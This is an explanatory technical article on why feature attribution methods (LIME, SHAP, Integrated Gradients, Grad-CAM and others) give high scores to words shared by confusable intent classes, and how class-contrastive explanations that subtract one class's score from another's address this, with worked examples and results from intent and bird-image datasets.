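# Why feature attributions highlight keywords shared by confusable classes, and what class-contrastive explanations do about it

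## Attribution scores, class scores and confusable classes

Feature attribution explains how a machine learning model processes a single input. It gives each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a region of an image) a score for its contribution to a chosen output of the model. Software usually displays the scores as highlighted words or as a heat map. The model being explained is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes.

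Suppose a voice assistant's classifier sorts requests by intent, meaning what the user wants done, and two of its intents are set_alarm and query_alarm. A user says "check my alarm", the classifier correctly picks query_alarm, and the explanation highlights "alarm". The highlight is accurate, since "alarm" does count in favour of query_alarm. But "alarm" counts about as much in favour of set_alarm, so highlighting it doesn't show how the classifier told the two apart. The word that separates them is "check", which isn't highlighted. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), a study of attribution scores in text classification, provides the pair of classes and the overlooked word "check", but the request is invented.

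Set_alarm and query_alarm are confusable classes because they are so close in meaning that a model often mistakes one for the other. "Alarm" is a shared keyword, a word that supports both classes about equally, and "check" is a discriminative cue, a detail that supports one class more than the other.

The words in a real request don't always match its intent label. In *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents*, Liu, Eshghi and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers how they would address a home robot and sorted the answers by intent. One query about alarms, "what alarms i have set", contains both words of the label set_alarm, while one request to set an alarm, "wake me up at nine am on friday", contains neither.

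### From a text to a class

A neural text classifier turns the text into a list of numbers and computes from that list one raw score for each class. This raw score is the logit of the class. A function called softmax then converts all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here z_c is the logit of class c, p_c is its probability, and the sum runs over all the classes. Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave these probabilities exactly as they are, because only the differences between logits matter. For any two classes a and b, the ratio of their probabilities is

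$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{z_a - z_b}$$

so the difference between the two logits settles which class is the more probable, and by how much.

An attribution method takes a model, an input and a target score, which is the model output to be explained. The target score can be the logit of one class, its probability, or the difference between two logits. The method returns one number for each part of the input, positive if that part raised the target score and negative if it lowered it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of the parts' contributions to the score relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of signal.

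### Four attribution methods

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, builds on the gradient: the rate at which the target score changes when one input number changes slightly. A gradient measured only at the input itself can miss an important feature, because the score may have levelled off there. Their example is the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2 it climbs from 0 to 1, yet its gradient at x = 2 is zero. Integrated Gradients therefore follows a straight line from the baseline x′ (a black image, or all-zero word vectors) to the actual input x and accumulates the gradients along the way:

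$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the target score and α marks the position on the line. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 percent. On a classifier that predicts the type of answer a question needs, the method highlighted "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer. It also highlighted the name "charles" as a trigger for yes/no questions, which was an accident of the training data.

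LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate variants of a text by deleting random subsets of its words, so that "check my alarm" yields "my alarm", "check my" and so on. They query the model for the probability of the class on each variant and then fit a linear model to the answers, choosing the weights w that make this sum small:

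$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

In this formula, f(z) is the probability for variant z, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros showing which words remain. The factor π_x(z) is larger for variants closer to the original text. Each word's weight is its attribution score. A cap on the number of words with a non-zero weight keeps the explanation short enough to read. For images, the procedure greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues say in a footnote that they explain each class separately when there are several.

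SHAP borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the gap between the model's output and its average output as the payout. The share of feature i is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

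N is the set of all features, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of feature i, which is how much the output changes when i is added to S. The fraction in front gives equal weight to every order in which features can be added. A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression yields Shapley values under one particular weighting of the variants, but LIME's own heuristic weighting does not yield them.

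Grad-CAM is a method for images. It works on convolutional networks, which process a picture into a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the logit z_c of a class, compute its gradient with respect to every cell of every map, and average the gradients over the Z cells of a map to get the weight of that map. The heat map is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values cut to zero:

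$$H_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k M_k\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial M_k(u,v)}$$

H_c is the heat map for class c, M_k is the k-th feature map, w_k is its weight, and M_k(u,v) is its value in the cell at row u and column v. The cut removes negative regions because they probably belong to other categories in the picture, and without it the heat map sometimes extended onto those categories. The heat map is coarse, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells for two networks widely used at the time. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heat map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat, and the one for "boxer" covers only the dog.

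In their standard form, all four methods explain one class at a time. That is enough for the cat and the dog, because the evidence for each animal is in a different part of the picture. When the classes are two similar bird species, the evidence for both is on the same body, so its location doesn't separate them.

### Fine-grained classes and the datasets that contain them

Telling such species apart is a case of fine-grained classification, which *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes as distinguishing subordinate categories within a general one, such as species of birds or models of cars. Many cues in an image support the right class, but only a few rule out the classes most similar to it. The same is true of texts when all the intents belong to one line of business. Much of the evidence on confusable classes comes from three datasets of user requests and one of bird photographs.

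Banking77 is the most fine-grained of the text collections. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues released it in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020). It contains 13,083 customer queries to a bank, labelled with 77 intents, some of which partly overlap. For example, "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" belongs to the intent for lost cards, while "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belongs to the intent for linking an existing card. Both contain "lost card", and a customer service system that confused the two intents would treat the second customer's card as still missing. Casanueva and colleagues warn that the meanings of individual words are not always enough to identify the intent, which is a problem for explanations that only score individual words.

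The alarm requests come from HWU64, a dataset that Liu and colleagues built from their crowd workers' answers. It has 25,716 requests under 64 intents. Liu and colleagues count 21 domains (alarms, cooking, transport and so on), while *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* lists 18. Many domains repeat the same few actions, such as set, query and remove, so the confusable pairs recur across domains. The crowd workers sometimes confused these actions too. When asked how they would delete an event from a calendar, one worker typed "PDA what is my next event?", which is a query. Liu and colleagues had to correct such cases by hand.

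CLINC150 is broader and has less overlap between its classes. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to test whether a system detects requests it doesn't support. It has 22,500 in-scope queries spread evenly over 150 intents, with 15 intents in each of 10 domains. Some papers give the size as 23,700 because they include the 1,200 out-of-scope queries.

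The standard image example is CUB-200, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014), an early study of image features from neural networks, describes many of the differences between the species as extremely subtle and sometimes hard even for humans to see. Annotators marked 15 body parts and 312 attributes in the photographs, so a researcher can check whether a heat map highlights the part of the bird that distinguishes its species.

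### "Why this class?" and "why this class rather than that one?"

Someone who asks why a classifier chose query_alarm may want to know which words in the request pointed to that class. "Alarm" and "check" are both good answers. If they ask why it chose query_alarm rather than set_alarm, only "check" answers the question. An answer to this second kind of question is a contrastive explanation, and the alternative named in the question, here set_alarm, is the contrast class.

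An explanation of why a class scored high can easily be mistaken for an explanation of why it scored higher than a similar class. In an example from the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues gave an image network a picture containing an acoustic guitar. The network's top prediction was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, followed by "acoustic guitar" at 0.24. LIME highlighted the fretboard as support for "electric guitar", and Ribeiro and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was behaving reasonably. The highlight explains why the network predicted a guitar, but acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so it doesn't explain why the network mistakenly ranked "electric guitar" above "acoustic guitar".

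The plain question is about the logit of one class, while the contrastive question is about the difference between two logits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem with heat maps for similar species to the choice of which score to explain, and consider the method of computing the explanation sound. For example, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala have similar blue bodies and differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Pointing to the blue body correctly answers "why Blue Grosbeak?" but doesn't help answer "why Blue Grosbeak rather than Grandala?".

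In one early test on text, the two questions picked out different features inside a model. Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, took 415 complaints to US financial companies that a network had correctly classified as "bank account". They scored each dimension of the network's internal representation of a complaint with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's score back through the network layer by layer. When they removed the 150 dimensions that scored highest for "bank account", the network reclassified 36 complaints as "credit card". When they instead ranked the dimensions by their score for "bank account" minus their score for "credit card" and removed the top 150, it reclassified 86. With "credit reporting" as the contrast class, the number rose from 37 to 100. The effect depended on the attribution method, since with plain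 gradients hardly any complaints moved to either class under either ranking.

With only two classes the distinction disappears, because the probability of one class depends only on the difference between the two logits. Several early demonstrations of attribution on text used two classes, including Ribeiro and colleagues' explanation of a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. A word that supported both classes equally would have received a score near zero in that setting. In Banking77, which has 77 classes, a word can raise the probability of one intent relative to 75 others without helping to separate that intent from its closest neighbour.

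### Explanations for people and explanations for training

Most attribution methods were first built to inform people. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier before they saw explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The explanations worked because they highlighted the snow, which the classifier used to tell the two animals apart. Highlighting fur, which wolves and huskies share, would have helped the students much less.

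Developers also use importance scores to train models. In explanation-guided learning, they train a model to reproduce a set of scores, called an attribution prior, in its own attributions. The scores may come from human annotators, an earlier version of the same model, or a larger model. A person who sees "alarm" highlighted can still read the rest of the request and notice "check", but in training the high score for "alarm" directly affects the loss.

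## Why words shared by two classes receive high scores

A small invented classifier shows how "alarm" can outrank "check". To compute the logit for each class, it multiplies the count of each word in the request by a weight and adds the results. "Alarm" has a weight of 3 for both query_alarm and set_alarm, "check" has a weight of 1 for query_alarm, and all other weights are 0. For "check my alarm", the logits are 4 for query_alarm, 3 for set_alarm and 0 for every other class. The classifier picks query_alarm, but without "check" the two alarm classes would tie.

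In a linear score each word contributes its weight, so the attributions are easy to read off. They depend on the target score:

| Target score | "check" | "my" | "alarm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of query_alarm | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Logit of set_alarm | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Logit of query_alarm minus logit of set_alarm | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score of 3 for "alarm" in the query_alarm logit is correct, because removing the word would lower that logit by 3. Removing it would lower the set_alarm logit by the same amount, so the difference between the two logits comes entirely from "check".

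Switching to another attribution method would not change the ranking. Integrated Gradients multiplies this logit's constant gradient, which is the word's weight, by the change in the word count from 0 to 1, so it returns the weight. The Shapley value is also the weight, because adding a word to any subset of the other words changes the logit by the same amount. LIME fits a linear model to this linear score, so it recovers the weights exactly if it has enough variants and no cap on the number of words. The methods can also agree closely on real language models, which aren't linear. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* reports a correlation of 0.8 between LIME and SHAP scores on Banking77.

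The logit of a single class is a standard target. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain this logit whenever a model has several classes. They sort the methods by five choices, such as the baseline and how a feature is removed, and argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to such assumptions. The target score isn't one of the five, but in the alarm example it alone determines which word ranks first.

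### Probabilities instead of logits

The probability of a class depends on all the logits, so it seems like a better target for attribution. Standard LIME uses it. In the alarm classifier, whether it helps depends on how many other classes there are. The table shows how much the probability of query_alarm falls when one word is deleted.

| Number of classes | Deleting "alarm" | Deleting "check" |
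|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.237 | 0.236 |
| 77 | 0.330 | 0.190 |

With two classes, the shared word "alarm" has no effect on the probabilities, because the difference between the logits is 1 with or without it. "Check" still ranks first when one unrelated class is added, but "alarm" moves narrowly ahead when a second is added. With 77 classes, as in Banking77, "alarm" is far ahead because it lowers the probability of 75 unrelated classes. Each of them has a probability of less than 0.01 when "alarm" is present, but their combined probability is about half, and it would be 95 percent without "alarm".

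Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the formula behind this pattern. If x is any input number, such as a word count, then

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\Big)$$

The sum is an average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A word raises the probability of class c only if it raises the logit of c by more than this average. For "alarm", which adds 3 to two logits and nothing to the rest, the formula becomes

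$$\frac{\partial p_{\text{query}}}{\partial x_{\text{alarm}}} = 3\,p_{\text{query}}\,(1 - p_{\text{query}} - p_{\text{set}})$$

The term in brackets is the probability the classifier still gives to unrelated classes. With three classes, it is about 0.01, and the gradient is 0.03 for "alarm" and 0.20 for "check". With 77 classes, it is about 0.50, and the gradient is 0.55 for "alarm" and 0.23 for "check".

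A classifier that already assigns nearly all its probability to alarm classes therefore has a very small gradient for "alarm", but methods that delete words can still give "alarm" a high score. Suppose all the weights in the 77-class version were three times as large, which raises the probability of query_alarm to 0.95. The gradient is then 0.004 for "alarm" and 0.137 for "check". Yet deleting "alarm" lowers the probability by 0.743, while deleting "check" lowers it by only 0.454. With an empty text as the baseline, the Shapley values are 0.614 for "alarm" and 0.325 for "check". Deleting "alarm" raises the probability of the unrelated classes that the full request had ruled out, so the shared word again receives a high score.

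Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability and, with few exceptions, saw no noticeable difference from the plain probability. For a simple gradient, the ranking can't change, because taking the logarithm divides every gradient by the same number, p_c.

There are still good reasons to explain logits. Probabilities understate a feature's contribution when other features already make the prediction certain. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, give the example of an output that a sigmoid function squeezes between 0 and 1. An input of 100 moves this output from 0.5 to almost exactly 1 and gets a score of 0.5. If a second input is also 100, each gets only 0.25, although each still adds 100 to the logit. Gradients of a probability also tend to vanish when the probability is close to 1, which is why Lerma and Lucas think Grad-CAM may do better with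 logits. They generally prefer probabilities for methods that accumulate gradients along a path. Neither target reliably gives the highest score to the feature that distinguishes two confusable classes.

### Words that support every class equally

Suppose that "my" adds 5 to the logit of every class. The logits for "check my alarm" become 9 for query_alarm, 8 for the class confused with it, and 5 for the unrelated classes. Of the query_alarm logit, "my" now contributes 5, "alarm" 3 and "check" 1. "My" therefore gets the highest score, even though deleting it would change no probability, because adding the same amount to every logit cancels in softmax.

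The added amount doesn't have to be constant. It can be any function g of the input, as long as it is the same for all classes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what this means for explanations. Adding g(x) to every logit adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient. The training loss for the correct class c stays as it was:

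$$-(z_c + g) + \log\sum_k e^{z_k + g} = -z_c - g + g + \log\sum_k e^{z_k} = -z_c + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every input while their logit attributions look nothing alike. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own and advise practitioners against tools that rely on it.

But logit explanations of ordinary networks usually look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret tried to find out why. They treat the exponential of a class's logit as a measure of how likely an input is among the inputs of that class. The logit's gradient then shows which changes would make the input more typical of the class. If they are right, a shared keyword should score high, because "alarm" makes a request more typical of both query_alarm and set_alarm, to the same degree.

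Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An ordinary network reached 78.0 percent accuracy. They trained a second network with a penalty that pulled its implied picture of each class towards the real data, and a third with a penalty that pushed it away. A separate classifier recognised 73 percent of the images generated from the second network, 59 percent of those from the ordinary one and 16 percent of those from the third. The networks ranked in the same order when Srinivas and Fleuret used their gradients to find pixels that could be removed without harming accuracy. But a network trained only to keep its gradients small did as well as the second one. The experiment supports the link between gradients and typical inputs, but it leaves open why ordinary training would produce that link.

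Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the algebra on Grad-CAM. In VGG19, a standard image network, they summed the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the heat map for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the top left corner of the picture. The altered network's heat map for "maze" highlighted the same corner. Heat maps computed from probabilities rather than logits didn't move.

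Because this shift came from deliberate tampering, it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces shifts this large. The example does show that training wouldn't correct such a shift, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term and so has zero gradient with respect to it.

The shift has a simple remedy. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, subtract from each feature's score its average score over all classes:

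$$C'_{ic} = C_{ic} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} C_{ik}$$

C_ic is the contribution of feature i to the logit of class c, and n is the number of classes. Subtracting a feature's average contribution over all classes removes what every class shares, so in the alarm classifier it takes "my" from 5 to 0. Only two of the 77 classes share "alarm", so its average is 6/77, or 0.08, and its corrected score is 2.92, compared with 0.99 for "check". With three classes, the corrected scores would be 1 for "alarm" and 0.67 for "check". With two classes, they would be 0 and 0.5.

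### Subtracting one explanation from another

To remove "alarm" one has to subtract the score for set_alarm itself. Often this takes no new method, because many attribution methods are linear in the target score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states the property as

$$A(\alpha F + \beta G) = \alpha A(F) + \beta A(G)$$

A is the attribution method, F and G are two target scores for the same input and baseline, and α and β are any two numbers. With α = 1 and β = −1, the attribution for F − G equals the attribution for F minus the attribution for G. In the alarm example, (1, 0, 3) minus (0, 0, 3) gives (1, 0, 0), which is the last row of the first table. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted attribution methods to satisfy this property, called linearity, so that explanations would preserve any linear structure inside the network.

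Integrated Gradients is linear because gradients and integrals are. Shapley values are linear because each is a sum of differences in the model's output, multiplied by fixed weights. LIME's regression is also linear if both classes use the same variants of the text and the same set of words. Grad-CAM is linear until its final step, which removes negative values.

Shrikumar and colleagues used such a subtraction to test DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.2 percent accuracy, then tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. They subtracted each pixel's score for the target class from its score for the original class and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to a fifth of the image. Without the subtraction, erasing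 the pixels that scored highest for 8 would also have damaged the 3, because an 8 contains nearly all the strokes of a 3. Across 1,000 images, one version of DeepLIFT shifted the odds towards the target class more than the other methods did.

Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, did poorly. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the missing negative values are the reason. Grad-CAM discards negative values only at the end, but this can still make the difference between two classes' heat maps wrong. Suppose an image region scores −1 for Blue Grosbeak and −4 for Grandala. The region favours Blue Grosbeak by 3 points, but it appears as 0 in both heat maps, so the difference between them is also 0. To keep the 3-point difference, the scores must be subtracted before negative values are discarded.

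Using probabilities causes a subtler failure. In the 77-class alarm classifier, deleting "alarm" lowers the probability of query_alarm by 0.330 and that of set_alarm by 0.121. The difference, 0.209, is nearly as large as the 0.231 for "check". Linearity still holds, but the result explains a difference between probabilities, which changes when both grow by the same factor. Using logarithms avoids this problem because log p_query − log p_set equals the difference between the two logits, where the contribution of "alarm" cancels exactly.

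Rescaling can reverse the sign of a word's score. If software divides each set of scores by its total, the explanation of query_alarm becomes 0.75 for "alarm" and 0.25 for "check", and the explanation of set_alarm becomes 1 for "alarm". Subtracting the second set from the first gives "alarm" a score of −0.25, as if it were evidence against query_alarm. A display that shows only the top word omits "check", the word that distinguishes the two classes, because "alarm" ranks first for both. LIME's cap on the number of words can also hide the distinguishing word.

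### Maps that barely change with the class

In the cases so far, the attributions were accurate and the target score was the problem. Some methods for images are themselves defective, because their heat maps hardly depend on the class, even when the classes are as different as a cat and a dog. These methods pass a relevance score back through the network layer by layer, as a gradient calculation does, but with altered rules. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why many of them fail.

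Passing relevance back through one layer means multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix. A common rule keeps only the positive contributions and scales them to add up to one, so the matrix has no negative entries. Multiplying many such matrices together produces, except in a few special cases, something ever closer to a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed lists of numbers. Applied to any starting list v, it gives

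$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{\top} v)$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the result is always a multiple of c. The chosen class affects only the starting list v, and changing v can rescale the heat map or flip its sign but not change its pattern.

Suppose one class starts from (1, 0), another starts from (0, 1), and each layer multiplies both lists by a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After one layer, the lists are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three, they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), so they barely depend on the class. The matrices in an ordinary gradient calculation contain negative as well as positive entries, which can keep the two lists different.

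Sixt and colleagues confirmed the effect on 200 images per network. They compared the heat map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one image, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. Sixt and colleagues think the defect was not widely noticed because the standard test images contain one object each, so few people had reason to map a second class.

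The affected methods include Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and the variants of layer-wise relevance propagation that treat positive and negative contributions separately. The basic variant of layer-wise relevance propagation isn't affected, since in many networks it equals the gradient multiplied by the input. DeepLIFT isn't affected either, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM avoid this convergence because they use either the true gradient or the model's outputs, though Sixt and colleagues caution that they may have other limitations. This defect therefore doesn't explain a high LIME or SHAP score for "alarm".

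Subtracting one class's map from another's helps little with the affected methods, because the two maps are nearly identical. One proposed fix divides each map by its total, then subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. Another changes the rule for the network's last layer so that negative weights count. According to Sixt and colleagues, neither fix removes the underlying convergence. The second does make the maps more sensitive to the class, but the researchers expect this gain to disappear in a network with more fully connected layers at the end.

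Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a competing explanation. They object that convergence to rank one explains the positive-only rule but not Guided Backpropagation, which produces very similar pictures. In their view, these methods all filter out negative terms, and this pulls the map towards the input image. They prove that the map is approximately a copy of the input in a network with one wide hidden layer and random weights, but rely on experiments for trained, deeper networks. Both accounts attribute the problem to the loss of negative values.

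Other image methods can be insensitive to the class for different reasons. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes a test with an artificial image feature that contributes to one output and has no effect on another. Two methods that search for the informative part of an image marked the feature for both outputs. The study suggests that all methods that remove or perturb parts of the input might share this problem. The alarm classifier is a counterexample, at least for logits, because deleting "alarm" leaves the logit of a weather intent at 0, so the word gets no credit for that class.

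The same calculation can help separate the two problems. If "alarm" scored high even in an explanation of the weather intent's logit, one would suspect the method or a shift common to all logits. If it scores high only for the alarm intents, both probably depend on it. Grad-CAM can be hard to judge this way because its heat maps for any two classes combine the same feature maps and differ only in the weights. *CASE* (2025), which proposes a contrastive alternative, reports that many methods of this family produce nearly identical maps for different classes.

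### Is the shared word wrong?

The word "alarm" is strong evidence for query_alarm over unrelated classes, so one could argue that it deserves its high score. In the 77-class version, the probability of query_alarm is the probability that the request belongs to either alarm class, multiplied by the probability of query_alarm given that it does.

| Request | Either alarm class | query_alarm, given an alarm class | query_alarm |
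|---|---|---|---|
| "check my alarm" | 0.499 | 0.731 | 0.365 |
| "check my" | 0.047 | 0.731 | 0.035 |
| "my alarm" | 0.349 | 0.500 | 0.174 |

Deleting "alarm" cuts the probability of an alarm class to less than a tenth of its original value but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the two alarm classes. Deleting "check" makes those two classes about equally likely.

The word "alarm" also gets a high contrastive score when the contrast class is unrelated. If a weather intent replaces set_alarm, the logit difference is 4 − 0 = 4, with attributions of 3 for "alarm" and 1 for "check". So "alarm" is evidence for query_alarm over the weather intent, but not over set_alarm.

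A contrastive explanation that highlights only "check" would hide why the model chose an alarm intent at all, since "check" could also open a request about a bank balance. Finer-CAM leaves some of the credit with the shared evidence by subtracting only part of the other class's logit. Cancellation is also less exact in a real network than in a word counter, because the effect of "alarm" may depend on the words around it. If "alarm" supports one alarm intent slightly more than the other, it should keep a small score in the contrast.

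## How much the explanations of close classes overlap

The alarm classifier's weights are invented, so they show that a shared word can outrank a discriminative cue, but not how often this happens in trained models. Researchers investigate this by counting how many of the top-scored words or pixels different classes share. For images, they have run controlled tests on several networks. The evidence for text is thin, and what is known about intents as close as query_alarm and set_alarm comes essentially from one dataset in one study.

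### Shared keywords in Banking77

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* applied LIME and SHAP to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open large language model, using the correct intent label of each Banking77 query as the output to explain. The two methods' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.8, where 1 means that one set of scores rises exactly in line with the other. At 0.8, a straight-line fit accounts for 64 percent of the variation. The study concludes that both methods concentrate on similar words, those strongly linked to the label.

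To find out whether classes share keywords, the study collected the words with high LIME scores for each intent and compared them across intents. Many intents had distinct keywords, but some shared a large part of theirs with others. The study calls the overlapping ones "confused classes" and reports separately that a classifier trained in the ordinary way made most of its errors among them.

The study doesn't give a formula for the overlap, the length of the keyword lists, or the number and names of the confused classes. A chart shows the overlap for the 15 most often misclassified intents but not for the other 62, so readers can't tell how unusual those values are. The comparison covers only LIME scores on Banking77.

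The choice of model also matters. The explanations describe Llama's predictions, while the errors came from RoBERTa, a much smaller classifier. The study presents adding a list of all the intents as a feature of its own method, so Llama apparently received only the query when LIME explained its predictions. Without that list, little in the prompt would lead a language model to favour words that separate one intent from another. An ordinary classifier learns all 77 intents together, so its explanations might overlap less.

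### From single texts to a list for each class

LIME scores the words of one query at a time, so a keyword list for a whole intent requires combining many explanations. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) presented an early method for doing this in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*. They wanted to describe the registers of web texts, which are kinds of text such as narratives, how-to guides and interactive discussions. They used XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to classify 38,760 English documents into eight registers.

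They trained the classifier on about two thirds of the documents and explained its predictions on the rest with Integrated Gradients. This method gives a score to every number in a word's vector, so they added these up to get one score per token, a word or a piece of a word. They then rescaled the scores within each document so that long and short texts would be comparable. A word made of several tokens received the highest of their scores. From each correctly classified document they kept only the 20 highest-scoring words, and they ranked the words of a class by their average score:

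$$\bar{s}_{w,c} = \frac{1}{|D_{w,c}|}\sum_{d \in D_{w,c}} s_{w,d,c}$$

Here s_{w,d,c} is the score of word w in document d for class c, and D_{w,c} is the set of documents of class c that contributed a score for w.

One odd document can raise a rare word's average enough to put it at the top of the list, so Rönnqvist and colleagues dropped words that occurred in five documents or fewer. They also repeated the whole procedure 100 times with new random splits of the data and kept only words selected in more than 60 percent of the runs. No word for the "spoken" register met this standard. It was a small class, and the classifier's accuracy on it varied widely from run to run.

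On average, 82 of a register's top 100 keywords appeared in no other register's list. This overlap is low, but the registers differ from each other much more than two intents about alarms do. Even so, "faq" was among the top words for both interactive discussion and informational description. Some sharing was likely, because the task allowed a document to belong to more than one register.

### A simple measure of overlap

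Suppose that the five top keywords for query_alarm are "alarm", "check", "set", "time" and "what", and that those for set_alarm are "alarm", "set", "wake", "time" and "morning". The two lists share "alarm", "set" and "time", which is three words out of five, or 0.6. Another common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two lists together:

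$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here it is 3/7, or 0.43. Both results depend on the length of the lists, so an overlap figure is hard to interpret without it. With only the top word from each list, both measures would be 1. With the top two, the lists would contain three different words, one of them shared, and the Jaccard index would be 0.33.

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jaccard index to compare explanation methods rather than classes. It applies five methods, including LIME and SHAP, to a model that sorts medical abstracts into five diagnostic categories. The methods largely agreed on the top 20 tokens for well-defined categories, but agreed much less when the diagnosis was uncertain. If Banking77 follows the same pattern, LIME and SHAP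 could agree less on the most confusable intents than the correlation of 0.8 suggests.

An overlap measure must also account for whether a word counts for or against a class. Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova (2025), in *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP*, studied two classifiers of what students say while solving a problem together. One assigns each remark to one of ten activities, such as "building shared understanding", and the other to a neutral, negative or positive emotional state. For each class, they averaged each word's SHAP scores and listed the 20 words with the largest averages, positive or negative. The overlaps below are calculated from these lists.

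| Pair of classes | Shared words out of 20 | Jaccard index | Shared words with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building shared understanding / using scripting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Using scripting / regulating scripting | 9 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Neutral state / negative state | 18 | 0.82 | 0 |

The neutral and negative states have nearly the same top words, yet the model recognised them better than any other class in the study. The signs of the words' scores explain why. "Huh", for example, scores 0.78 for the negative state and −0.77 for the neutral one, so it separates the two states very well. A measure that ignored the signs would count it as a shared keyword.

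The mirrored scores probably result from the choice of target score. Five words appear in the lists for all three emotional states, and each word's three scores sum to within 0.01 of zero. This is expected if the target was a probability, because a word that raises the probability of one class must lower the combined probability of the others by the same amount. With so few examples of the positive state, the task was close to a choice between two classes, where a word can't support both.

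Wong and colleagues also found words that actually supported several classes. "Comparing", "overall" and "alcohol" each supported three activities that the model recognised badly or not at all. But two of the three activities had only 18 and 41 training examples, so the model may have had too little data to learn them.

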